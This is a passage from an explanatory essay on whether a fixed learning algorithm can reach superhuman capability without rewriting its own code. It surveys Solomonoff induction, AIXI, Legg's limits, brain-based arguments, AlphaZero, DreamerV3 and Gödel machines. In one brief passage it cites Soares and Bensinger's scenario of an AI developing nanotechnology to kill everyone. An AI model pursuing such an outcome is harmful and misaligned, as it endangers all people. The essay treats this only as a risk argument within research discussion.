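For a proof of 1,000 bits, $c_p$ is about $10^{309}$ steps, if we set the unspecified constant in the last factor to 1. A real proof that a program is correct and fast would be far longer. The algorithm can save its progress through the proofs, so it does most of this work only once, but even that is infeasible. Hutter admits that the constants are "tremendous" and offers the paper partly as a warning about notation that hides them.

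The proof requirement can't be dropped either. Manuel Blum showed in the 1960s that for some problems, every program has a faster one. Hutter avoids this result by ignoring programs without proofs.

### Solomonoff induction

Both methods need a problem that somebody has specified. A learner usually has only its observations, and has to predict what comes next. Ray Solomonoff proposed a general way to do this in 1964. Write the observations so far as a string of bits $x$, and let $U$ be a universal machine. *Solomonoff induction* assigns to $x$ the probability

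$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p) = x*} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where the sum runs over all programs whose output begins with $x$. This is the chance that $U$ would print $x$ if we chose its program by tossing a coin for each bit. To predict the next bit, we compare $\xi(x0)$ with $\xi(x1)$.

Suppose the data are 0101010. A 10-bit program prints 01 forever, and a 20-bit program prints these seven bits and then only zeros. The shorter program has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times the weight of the longer one. If these were the only candidates, the probability that the next bit is 1 would be 1,024/1,025.

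This predictor makes at most $K$ errors, however long the sequence goes on, where $K$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the sequence. The programs start with a total weight of at most 1, and a program drops out as soon as it prints a wrong bit. Each time the predictor is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight drops out. But the shortest program that prints the true sequence never drops out, and its weight is $2^{-K}$. The total therefore never falls below $2^{-K}$, so it can halve at most $K$ times.

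Solomonoff proved a similar bound for random sources. Let $\mu$ be any computable probability distribution that generates the data. As Hutter (2003) presents it in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\xi(0 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(0 \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2} \ln 2 \cdot K(\mu) + c.$$

The left side adds up the squared differences between the predicted and the true probabilities over all time. For a source of 1,000 bits, the bound is about 347 plus a constant. The sum can stay below a finite bound only if the differences shrink towards zero, so the predictions converge to the true probabilities.

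These are small amounts of data. If Turing was right that a program of about $10^9$ bits could pass for a person, a Solomonoff predictor following such a program's conversations would wrongly predict at most about a billion bits of its replies, roughly 125 megabytes, however long the conversations continued.

But no computer can run Solomonoff induction. Computing $\xi(x)$ exactly would require knowing which programs will ever print $x$, and the halting problem makes this impossible in general. A computer can approximate $\xi(x)$ by running more and more programs for longer and longer. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that the approximate predictions converge in the limit, but a later one may be worse than an earlier one, and nobody can tell how close the current one is. Any computable rule for when to stop and issue a prediction turns the method into a computable predictor,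 which is no longer universal.

The bound also depends on the machine $U$, because a program may be short in one language and long in another. Switching machines changes $K$ by at most a constant, but Sterkenburg notes that for a given sequence the difference can be any size. We could design a language in which a short command prints a particular trillion-digit string, or behaves like a superhuman scientist. Learning either would then be easy, because the designer had already put the knowledge in. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) uses this to defend Solomonoff induction. It considers a version that starts from a given stock of accessible information, and proves that another predictor can beat this version only by as much as that predictor "knew the answer" in advance.

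### AIXI and its bounded version

Prediction is only part of what people want from a capable system, which also has to act. In 2000 Hutter combined Solomonoff induction with planning in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The resulting agent, *AIXI*, takes an action $a_k$ at each step $k$ and receives a percept $e_k$, which includes a reward $r_k$. If its life ends at step $m$, it chooses

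$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} (r_k + \cdots + r_m) \sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1 \ldots a_m) = e_1 \ldots e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Each $q$ is a program that might be the agent's world. A program counts only if it would have produced everything the agent has perceived so far, given the agent's actions, and shorter programs count for more. For each possible future, AIXI multiplies the total reward by the weight of the worlds that would produce that future. It averages over percepts, which it can't control, and maximizes over its own actions. It then takes the first action of the best plan and repeats the calculation at the next step.

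Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat this theory as the endpoint of machine intelligence in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). If they are right, a fixed formula defines the upper limit of machine intelligence. They list recursive improvement as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, alongside scaling, new paradigms and large collectives of agents.

The guarantees for AIXI are weaker than those for Solomonoff induction because an agent that acts can make a mistake it can't undo. Suppose the first action opens one of two doors, one leading to permanent reward and the other to none, and no evidence shows which is which. Any agent will choose wrongly in one of the two possible worlds, and later learning can't correct the mistake. Hutter therefore shows that no universal agent approaches the best possible average reward in every environment. He presents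 AIXI's optimality as a claim he expects to hold, and proves only some weaker properties. He and Jan Leike later showed that every policy has one of these properties, Pareto optimality, when the class of environments is as wide as AIXI's, so having it doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other agent.

AIXI is also separate from the world it reasons about. Its environment can send it percepts but can't damage it or change its code, so AIXI can't represent self-modification. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) builds on Hutter's framework to define an agent that is part of its environment.

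AIXI is uncomputable, so Hutter constructed a version, *AIXItl*, that a computer could run in principle. Its three settings are a maximum program length $l$, a maximum time $t$ per step, and a maximum proof length $l_P$.

1. Before it starts, it goes through all strings of length $l_P$ and picks out the proofs that some program never overestimates its own future reward.
2. It keeps the programs from these proofs that have at most $l$ bits.
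3. At every step, it runs each of them for up to $t$ units of time. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward to come.
4. AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate, observes the result, and goes back to the third stage.

AIXItl is at least as good as every program within its limits, by a measure that compares these provable estimates. Its code hardly grows when the limits rise, because $l$, $t$ and $l_P$ are just numbers in it, and writing down "one billion" takes only about 30 bits. It seems reasonable to treat the limits as a resource, like the size of a network, and so to count AIXItl as a single fixed learner that gets more capable as they rise. Hutter concludes that if any Turing machine outperforms human intelligence, AIXItl will too, within the same time up to an "(unfortunately very large) constant factor".

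That factor is about $2^l$ per step, a number with about 300 million digits if $l$ is $10^9$ bits, as Turing guessed. The search for proofs beforehand takes even more computation. The guarantee also has a gap, because AIXItl would reject a program that acts very well but has no provable estimate of its future reward. It would probably reject today's large neural networks, since nobody knows how to prove such estimates for them.

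### A sequence that defeats any predictor

Solomonoff induction learns every computable sequence, but no computable predictor can do the same. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved this impossibility in 1963, in a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of induction. His proof is a *diagonal argument*, which uses the predictor itself to construct a sequence that the predictor fails to learn.

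Let $p$ be any computable predictor. Run it on the empty string and write down the opposite of its prediction as the first bit. Run it on that bit and write down the opposite again, and so on:

$$x_{n+1} = 1 - p(x_1 \ldots x_n).$$

Suppose a simple predictor always predicts the bit that has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie, and each bit of a sequence is the opposite of its prediction. It first predicts 0, so the first bit is 1. It then predicts 1, so the second bit is 0. Now there is a tie, so it predicts 0 and the third bit is 1. The resulting sequence, 101010…, is easy to continue, but this predictor gets every bit wrong.

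Even a better predictor fails on some sequence, though a less obvious one. Predicting with probabilities doesn't help much, because we can always choose the bit that the predictor considers less likely, and it then does no better than chance. Solomonoff induction avoids this problem only because it is uncomputable, so no program can work out its predictions and print the opposite bits.

The opposite sequence is also barely more complex than the predictor. To generate it, we need a copy of the predictor and a few instructions for running it and flipping the result. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, used this fact in 2006 to work out how complex a powerful predictor has to be. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, he counts a predictor as having learned a sequence if it makes no more errors after some point. His theorem is that any predictor $p$ that can learn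 every computable sequence of complexity up to $n$ must satisfy

$$K(p) > n - c,$$

where $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $n$ or $p$. The proof takes two steps. The predictor can't learn its own opposite sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity above $n$. But the sequence is at most a constant more complex than the predictor, so the predictor's complexity must be about $n$ or higher.

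Legg also shows that about $n$ bits are enough. His predictor runs all programs of up to $n$ bits and follows one that agrees with the data. To keep it from waiting forever for output from programs that have stopped printing, he builds in the number of programs that print forever. Once that many have printed enough, the predictor can ignore the others. This number takes about $n$ bits to write down, and no general method can compute it. The predictor's power therefore depends on built-in information about which programs stop printing, and Legg concludes that predicting the hardest sequences requires information that a predictor can't learn from the sequences themselves.

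### The limit on programs that rewrite themselves

Powerful predictors have to be complex, and a fixed learner may have only a few pages of code, so it might seem at first that the code has to grow.

But a program can't get around the theorem by rewriting itself. Suppose a program starts with 10,000 bits of code and rewrites itself after every bit it sees. Its next prediction still depends only on its starting code and the data so far, so we can calculate that prediction by running the program and letting it make its changes. The self-modifying program is therefore a single computable predictor with a complexity of at most about 10,000 bits. This is true even if its code grows to a billion bits, because the starting code and the data are enough to reproduce the rest. We can construct a sequence that defeats it by running it, rewrites included, and writing down the opposite of each prediction.

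A self-modifying program could do better by taking in outside information, for example from a library or a human teacher, but a fixed learner could use the same sources. As with the super-Turing networks, the advantage would come from the information rather than the self-modification.

Legg proves another limit that affects self-modifying and fixed programs alike. In any consistent formal system, there is a level of complexity beyond which no proof can show that a given predictor learns all sequences up to that level. Otherwise a short program could search through the proofs until it found such a predictor and print it, which would make the predictor simpler than such a predictor can be. Legg estimates the level at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system. This is a problem for AIXItl and Hutter's algorithm, which rely on proofs, and for any program that rewrites itself only after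 proving that the change is good. Legg expects that the development of very general predictors will have to become mainly experimental at some point.

### What "arbitrarily high capability" can mean

If arbitrarily high capability means learning every computable sequence, no computable system can have it. But we should look at which sequences a given system can't learn before rejecting claim (a), unlimited capability in the limit.

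Legg describes a short predictor that fails only on sequences that are extraordinarily slow to compute. After $n$ bits of data, it runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps and follows the first one that agrees with the data. It learns every sequence, however complex, whose first $n$ bits some program can print in fewer than $2^n$ steps, for all large enough $n$. For $n = 1{,}000$ that limit is about $10^{301}$ steps, more than any physical computer could carry out. The predictor does fail on the sequence in which each bit is the opposite of its prediction, but generating that sequence means simulating the predictor, which can take about $4^n$ steps, so nobody will ever see a thousand bits of it.

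The diagonal argument matters more in practice when computing time is limited. Legg notes that his theorem also holds for measures of complexity that include time, because flipping a bit takes almost no time. If a learner takes a million steps to make each prediction, an opponent with a copy of its code and data can make every prediction wrong using slightly more than a million steps. In a game where the learner must guess which side of a coin the opponent will show, the opponent can run the copy and show the other side. The learner could guess by tossing a coin of its own, but it would then win only half the rounds on average. A self-modifying learner is just as vulnerable, since the opponent can copy its starting code and let the copy rewrite itself too.

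A sensible version of claim (a) would therefore be that a fixed learner with enough data and compute can learn any task that some physically possible system can learn. Legg's short program is essentially a proof of this for prediction. For agents that act, AIXItl gives a weaker result, with exceptions for mistakes that can't be undone and for good programs that lack the right proofs. Neither a fixed learner nor a self-modifying system can go beyond this, so the limit is not an objection to the claim.

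Claim (b), capability well above human level with feasible resources, is still open. Every computable method in these proofs tries programs or proofs more or less blindly, so it needs exponentially more time as the solution gets longer. A practical fixed learner would need a much better way of choosing which ones to try first, either built in or learned early from its data.

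## The argument from brains and from existing general learners

People learn languages, trades and sciences from a few decades of their own experience. Several writers on AI conclude that some fixed learning algorithm must be far better than blind search, because each of us is born with one. They take this as evidence for claim (b), and also cite AI programs that have learned very different tasks with the same code.

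### The brain as a universal learning machine

Jacob Cannell set out one version of this view in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015). His universal learning machine starts with a built-in preference for some models of the world over others, an initial measure of how good an outcome is, and a general learning algorithm, and it learns everything else. Before it has any experience, it consists of a small amount of code and a large store filled with noise.

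Cannell thinks the human brain is close to a fixed general learner. The genes specify the learning machinery, the reward system, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and the brain learns the rest from experience. He guesses that culture accounts for 99.999% of the adult mind. In his view, a universal learner doesn't need new code to gain new abilities, and a large enough one with the right training could become a superintelligence.

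Cannell argues against the view that natural selection equipped the mind with many specialized programs, such as one for recognizing faces. Cannell's best evidence comes from rewired brains. In 2000, Sharma and colleagues rerouted nerves from the eyes of ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That region developed features typical of visual cortex and worked as visual cortex, though not quite as well as normal visual cortex does. In 2011, Thaler and colleagues found that blind people who navigate by echoes process them mainly in cortex that sighted people use for vision.

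A commenter objected that the same brain regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, and that damage to one can cause a specific disability, such as face blindness, from which people often never fully recover. Cannell replied that damage to hardware also destroys whatever it has learned. The rewiring experiments show that the cortex is flexible, but the ferrets' weaker vision is consistent with some built-in specialization.

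This dispute matters less for the fixed learner than it might seem. An innate program for recognizing faces would be part of the brain's original code, and nobody rewrites it during their life. So if the brain is full of such programs, it is still a fixed learner, just one with longer code that engineers would find harder to reproduce. (Cannell himself calls what the brain does "continuous recursive self-improvement", a broad use of the term, much like Goertzel's description of the brain as self-modifying.)

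### Superintelligence without self-rewriting

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to help make future AI safe, similarly describes the cortex as more or less one learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units and starting from random settings. The design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet people with this design invented farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. Byrnes infers that there is a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. He forecasts that once people have written it, an AI running it could learn industrial design or how to control a new robot the way a person does, without anyone developing new code.

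Byrnes expects such an AI to become superintelligent even without recursive self-improvement. He lists what it could have that people lack: more neurons, higher speed, better motivation, more of whatever distinguishes geniuses, and the ability to copy itself and merge what the copies learn. More neurons and higher speed are just resources. The others may need different code, but people could write it before training begins, so the system would still be a fixed learner. He accepts that an AI able to do excellent AI research could speed up further progress. But he thinks the extra speed would change little, because the AI would already be far better than people at nearly everything else by then.

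He guesses that training a human-level AI of this kind would take a couple of weeks on roughly one gaming graphics card, and that people would need 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence. But these are guesses about an algorithm that nobody has, and he says that nobody knows how the cortex works. He also expects that large language models will never get this far, although most of the AI safety researchers he is arguing with expect them to.

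Soares and Bensinger, in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), write that people might stumble into an AI "that can do crazy stuff before it does much self-improvement." If its mind is large and messy, it might work out nanotechnology well enough to kill everyone before it understands itself well enough to improve itself. They still think self-improvement could well matter early on. Their claim is weaker than (b), since a system could be extremely dangerous in one field without being well above human level in most others.

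Alexey Turchin, another writer on AI risk, has argued that many small improvements at different levels, such as hardware, learning and code, could add up to a mild form of superintelligence without recursive self-improvement. Some of those improvements are changes to the system's own code, so his argument supports the claim that recursion is unnecessary more than the claim that a fixed learner is enough.

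### How much of the credit belongs to culture

The argument from human history can be laid out in five steps:

1. The brain's learning algorithm has changed very little over recorded history.
2. In the same period, what people can do has grown enormously, from the first writing to computers and Moon landings.
3. So a learning algorithm can support an enormous growth in capability without changing.
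4. Engineers could in principle run a similar algorithm on computers, with more memory, speed and experience than any person has.
5. So a fixed learner could become much more capable than people are.

Byrnes's claim that the brain's design stayed the same is plausible, though he doesn't try to measure whether it did. A child whose parents can't read may grow up to be a physicist, which would be odd if physics depended on recent genetic changes.

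The more serious objection is that the growth came from culture, institutions and tools rather than from brains. François Chollet, creator of the Keras neural network library, argues this in his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. A gifted person 10,000 years ago probably spoke one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. The same brain would achieve far more today because of its surroundings. Chollet concludes that most of our intelligence is in our civilization, and that a superhuman brain in a human body would probably achieve no more than a smart person does now.

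The economist Robin Hanson also emphasizes accumulated culture. In his debate with Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI might take off, Hanson argued that progress would be gradual and widely shared. Soares and Bensinger summarize his position as "the power is in the culture". Cannell quotes him with approval as expecting superintelligences to get their abilities mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources", with new architectures adding little. This view is close to what a defender of the fixed learner would say.

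Culture does not refute the claim that fixed algorithms can support this growth. Books, mathematics and tools are external memory for a large population of learners whose own code stays the same, and a fixed AI could read and write such a memory too. But the objection does change what history is evidence for. The thing that went from clay tablets to computers was a population of billions over thousands of years, with a growing library. We can't conclude that a single fixed learner would get as far alone, or that it would do so quickly. (One could also count writing or the scientific method as changes to how a civilization learns, and so as a kind of self-modification.)

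Evidence about children fits this mixed picture. Chollet points out that children who grow up without human company never develop normal human abilities, though he admits that such evidence is scarce. Byrnes points to children who grew up among other people but without a grammatical language and created one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. If both are right, the learning algorithm needs other learners around it, but those learners don't need to already have the abilities it will develop.

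### Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet

Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Chollet was arguing against runaway self-improvement, but much of his argument and much of the reply would also apply to a fixed learner.

Chollet claims that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because of the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no algorithm beats chance when we average over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that the real world is not an average of all possible problems, since its future resembles its past in ways that a learner can use. He compares methods for predicting a coin. One method always gives heads a 73% chance. Another, Laplace's rule, gives heads a probability of

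$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

after $M$ heads and $N$ tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, this is 151/227, or about two thirds. Laplace's rule can learn any fixed bias, so it is more general than the 73% method. But on the sequence *heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails* it only ever learns that heads come up a third of the time, while a person soon sees the pattern. A person is therefore more general than Laplace's rule, and Solomonoff induction is more general than a person. Yudkowsky is right here, and the theorem is no obstacle to a fixed learner that becomes very capable in our world.

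Chollet also argues that if brains mattered so much, people with exceptionally high IQs would achieve far more than they do. Yudkowsky answers that the range of human ability is too narrow for us to infer much about what lies beyond it. If a new mental ability needed ten genes and half of the population carried each one, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favor the combination. Complicated mental machinery therefore has to be nearly universal in a species. Einstein had much the same machinery as everyone else, and his brain was not a hundred times larger. This reasoning also supports the claim that the brain's algorithm is old, because a complicated new part would take a very long time to spread to everyone.

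Yudkowsky's main example on culture is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Human players had built up their knowledge of Go from recorded games and generations of teachers. AlphaGo Zero started from scratch and surpassed all of that knowledge in three days. Yudkowsky adds that human civilization also had no outside teacher, so he sees no strong reason why a more general program couldn't surpass human science in the same way. Neither example involved anything he would call a seed AI.

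The example shows that a single system can outdo what a civilization has built up. But it is weaker evidence about science than Yudkowsky suggests. A Go program can play millions of games and learn at once who won each one, because the rules are complete and take little compute to simulate. A scientist often has to build something and wait for the result. Yudkowsky admits that someone might answer his comparison, and that no theorem settles the matter.

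### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, is a useful test of how general a fixed learner can be. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used the same learning algorithm and network architecture, and nearly all the same settings, for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

Its network takes a board position $s$ and outputs a probability for each possible move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate $v$ of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, a search uses these outputs to explore promising continuations, and produces improved move probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. When the game ends with result $z$, gradient descent changes the weights $\theta$ to reduce

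$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the error in predicting the result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10% and the search, after looking ahead, gives it 60%. Training then raises the network's probability, so the next search starts from a better guess and can find even better moves. The program gets better at producing its own training data while its code stays the same.

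| Game | Training time to overtake a leading program | Final match of 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 hours, to overtake Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | Under 2 hours, to overtake Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 8 hours, to overtake AlphaGo Lee | 60 wins and 40 losses against a version of AlphaGo Zero |

The short training times depended on a lot of hardware, including 5,000 of Google's specialized chips just to generate games. But AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while searching only 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. It made up for the difference by choosing better positions to search.

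*Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game player can be both general and strong. It also supports Byrnes's analogy. He notes that AlphaZero took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human, but very little more to go far beyond it. At least in these games, a fixed learner does not naturally stop at human level.

AlphaZero's generality is narrow, however. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, so the copy that plays chess can't play Go. They also gave each copy the rules, which let it simulate the consequences of any move exactly. Soares and Bensinger treat AlphaZero as confirmation that AI will far exceed people in general, but results from board games with supplied rules can't show that on their own.

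### DreamerV3

DreamerV3 has to learn how its world works. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) tested it on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, simulated robots and three-dimensional mazes. It used the same *hyperparameters*, settings such as the size of each learning step, in every domain, whereas most learning programs of this kind need an expert to retune them for each new one.

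It trains three networks together. A world model learns to predict the results of actions, a critic estimates future reward, and an actor chooses actions. The actor and critic learn from imagined 16-step sequences that the world model generates, so they need less experience of the real task.

Much of the design deals with differences in scale. A reward might be 1 in one game and 1,000 in another, and a learning step that suits one would be far too large or too small for the other. DreamerV3 therefore compresses large numbers with the function

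$$\mathrm{symlog}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,\log(|x| + 1),$$

which turns 1 into about 0.69 and 1,000 into about 6.91. A thousandfold difference becomes a tenfold one, and the same settings can cope with both.

DreamerV3 matched or beat most of the specialized programs in their own domains. On one Atari benchmark, Hafner and colleagues excluded the best earlier method, EfficientZero, because its test conditions differed. They also tested versions with 12 million to 400 million weights on two of the tasks. Larger versions scored higher and needed less experience with the same settings, as a defender of the fixed learner would hope.

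DreamerV3's best-known result is in the video game *Minecraft*, where a player has to obtain a sequence of 12 items, including wood, stone and iron tools, to reach a diamond. Experienced players need about 20 minutes. All ten DreamerV3 agents found diamonds within 100 million steps, or roughly 1,400 hours of play, without any human examples. Each agent trained for nine days on one graphics processor, whereas an earlier system that learned from recordings of human play used 720 processors for nine days. Hafner and colleagues did make one part of the game easier by speeding up block breaking, which normally requires holding a button down for hundreds of steps.

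These results show that one fixed program can learn a wide range of tasks without an expert's help, but not that a single learner can accumulate knowledge across tasks. Hafner and colleagues leave the problem of learning one world model across domains to future research. A person who has played one video game usually learns the next one faster, and the argument from brains depends heavily on this kind of accumulation.

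The comparison with other programs also shows how much the choice of code matters. On 30 maze-like tasks, DreamerV3 did better with 100 million steps than two earlier programs did with a billion. Those programs were not designed to use little data, so the comparison favors DreamerV3, but a tenfold reduction in data from better code is still relevant to claim (c), about keeping up with rivals that change their code.

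DreamerV3 is the third version of its program. The first could handle only tasks with continuous controls, such as moving a robot's joints, and the second surpassed people at Atari games. To get one program that worked across all eight domains, its designers changed the architecture, the learning rule and the way it stores experience. Others have since changed it further. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) notes that DreamerV3 reaches diamonds only occasionally, suggests that its recurrent network may forget too much over long tasks, and adds a transformer. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, which also learns from recorded play and still finds diamonds in only 0.7% of games. A larger DreamerV3 with more experience might have found diamonds reliably without new code, but Hafner and colleagues tested the effect of size on other tasks, so their results don't show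 whether it would.

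## The case that very high capability needs self-modification

DreamerV3 needed far less data than some older programs because people had written better code. A learner that can't rewrite its own code has only the improvements its designers found, which could be a serious handicap if code matters this much.

### A ceiling set by the fixed parts

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, divides an agent into fixed elements such as unmodifiable code, transient ones such as activations, and learned ones such as weights. He argues that the fixed elements limit how well the agent can ever perform, however long it learns. Making some of them modifiable "can only increase that upper bound", because the agent could always set the newly free parts back to their old values. If $J(\theta, c)$ is the performance of an agent with learned elements $\theta$ and structure $c$,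 and $c_0$ is the original structure, then

$$\max_{\theta,\,c} J(\theta, c) \;\ge\; \max_{\theta} J(\theta, c_0).$$

Suppose a program can fit only straight lines, and its data come from the curve $y = x^2$, with $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best line is $y = 1/3$, which leaves a mean squared error of 4/45, or about 0.09. More data won't reduce that error. If the program could add an $x^2$ term to its own code, the error would fall to zero, and it could still fit straight lines by setting the new coefficient to zero.

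The inequality is correct, but its two sides may be equal. Another program might start with straight lines and add a higher power of $x$ whenever it had enough data to estimate one. Without changing its code, it could approximate any continuous curve as closely as we like. So the line-fitting program did badly because its code allowed too few curves, and a fixed program can allow many more. If a fixed learner can run any program and its memory can grow, no computable skill is above its ceiling.

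Schaul notes that some parts always stay frozen, since even an agent that can edit all of its code depends on the basic operations of its hardware and ultimately on the laws of physics. He also makes an exception for learning dynamics that interfere. This exception seems large, because the inequality compares the best settings that exist, and a learner still has to find them. Suppose a network can change its own step size and, after a misleading stretch of data, sets it to zero. Gradient descent then changes nothing, including the step size, so the network can't undo the change. Its best possible performance is the same as before, but it will now do worse than a network that could never change its step size.

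### The price of a hardwired search

A fixed learner with no ceiling on its capability might still be uselessly slow. Levin search and Hutter's algorithms solve very wide classes of problems, but they need an astronomical amount of computation. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) puts their typical slowdown at a factor of far more than $10^{1000}$. He argues that this slowdown is permanent because their search procedures are hardwired. A system that could replace its own search procedure might avoid it.

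Sorting is a milder example from ordinary programming. A simple method for sorting $n$ items takes about $n^2$ steps, and a better one takes about $n \log_2 n$. For a million items, that is $10^{12}$ steps against 20 million, so the better method is about 50,000 times as fast on the same hardware. If a learner's own learning rule is as wasteful as the simple sorting method, keeping it could make the computation infeasible. This directly challenges claim (b), capability well above human level with feasible resources.

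### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine* is a design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own software once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. It works as follows:

1. **Initial code.** The program starts with a problem solver, which could be any ordinary learning algorithm, and a proof searcher. The two share the computer's time.
2. **Axioms.** The proof searcher has formal statements that describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, the costs and rewards of actions, and whatever its designers know about the environment. They also define the goal, typically the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life at time $T$:
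$$u = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau = \text{now}}^{T} r(\tau)\right].$$
3. **Proof search.** The searcher tests *proof techniques*, which are programs that write proofs, and divides its time among them much as Levin search does. A technique can add only axioms, valid inferences and observed facts about the machine's memory, so it can't produce an invalid proof. It also proposes a new program.
4. **Target theorem.** The search succeeds when it proves that switching to the new program at a certain time has higher utility than carrying on with the old one.
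5. **Switch.** The machine checks that this time hasn't already passed, then hands control to the new program. The new program may overwrite everything in the software, including the proof searcher.

The machine can have axioms about itself without circularity, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text. Keeping the old program includes continuing to search, so a proof that switching is better also shows that switching is better than waiting for another rewrite, and the machine doesn't simply take the first improvement it finds. The proof's conclusion holds relative to the stated goal, and only if the axioms are consistent.

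Schmidhuber describes a case in which the machine easily escapes a huge overhead. Its first problem solver is AIXItl, which has to finish an enormous search through proofs before it acts. The environment gives the most reward to an agent that keeps pressing a lever, and the axioms contain enough information to prove this quickly. The machine proves that it should interrupt AIXItl's preparations and start pressing, whereas AIXItl alone would have continued preparing.

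But the Gödel machine has to find its first useful proof with its original searcher, with the same exponential slowdown as Levin search. So it can remove the slowdown from later searches only if the first search is short enough to finish. In practice, designers would have to supply axioms that make it easy to prove that some rewrite is worthwhile.

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, and the main obstacle seems to be the proofs. It might be easy to prove that a subroutine will run twice as fast, but it's much harder to prove that a new architecture will earn more reward over the rest of the machine's life in an uncertain world. Researchers usually adopt a new neural network because it does better in tests, so a Gödel machine, like AIXItl, would have to reject most of the changes that have improved real AI systems. Even with unlimited resources, it must ignore any improvement it can't prove,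 and by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, every consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic has some true statements it can't prove.

A program can also test changes to itself instead of proving beforehand that they will help. In earlier work, Schmidhuber and his colleagues used a *success-story algorithm*, which lets a program modify itself and later undoes any modifications that were not followed by a faster rate of reward. They report that it solved a complex task in an environment the program could only partly observe. Testing is far more practical than requiring proof, but it gives up the guarantee that made the Gödel machine interesting.

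The efficiency argument also assumes that fixed code implies a fixed search procedure, although even Levin search can update its probabilities from experience. Schmidhuber's own Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, an extension of Levin search, also reuses earlier solutions. It spends half its time on programs that build on its latest success and half on fresh starts, and the programs it saves can change the probabilities that guide later searches. If the old solutions help, the next search may be vastly cheaper, and if they don't, it loses only a modest factor. An interpreter that runs stored procedures might be tens of times slower than direct execution, but this is negligible next to $10^{1000}$. (One may doubt whether a learner that keeps its search procedure in editable memory is still "fixed" in any sense that matters.)

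### Problems with no fastest program

Blum's speed-up theorem looks as if it should help the case for rewriting. Take any computable function $r$, however fast it grows. Blum proved that there is a computable function $f$ such that for every program $p$ that computes $f$, some other program $q$ also computes it and satisfies

$$r\big(T_q(n)\big) \le T_p(n)$$

for all but finitely many inputs $n$, where $T_p$ and $T_q$ are the running times. If $r(t) = 2^t$ and $p$ takes $2^{1000}$ steps on some large input, then $q$ takes at most 1,000. There is then a third program that is exponentially faster than $q$, and so on without end. The running time on one particular input can't keep falling forever, so later programs in the chain pull ahead only on larger and larger inputs.

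For such a function, any program that computes it is exponentially slower than some other program. This includes a program that computes $f$ while rewriting itself, because it still counts as a single program, just as it did for prediction. So the theorem doesn't show that a capable system should keep replacing its program.

The faster programs also have to be found, and Blum proved in 1971 that no general procedure can take a program for a function and return one that is significantly faster on all but finitely many inputs. In discussing the Gödel machine's limits, Schmidhuber cites the speed-up theorem as a source of cases where the machine could never prove that a rewrite is useful. The functions in Blum's proof are also artificial. For these reasons, the theorem doesn't help the case for self-modification.

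### Improvement that compounds

In his case for seed AI, Yudkowsky argues that strong self-improvement compounds. Each gain makes the AI better at improving itself, so the next gain may be larger or come sooner. This bears most directly on claim (c), keeping pace with rivals that change their code, because even a small advantage in growth rate eventually becomes a large lead.

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, examines a simple model of this process from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The rate at which intelligence $I$ grows is *optimization power*, the effort that goes into improving the system, divided by *recalcitrance*, the system's resistance to improvement. If the system contributes $\alpha I$ of the effort, outside researchers contribute $\beta$, and recalcitrance is a constant $k$, then

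$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\alpha I + \beta}{k}.$$

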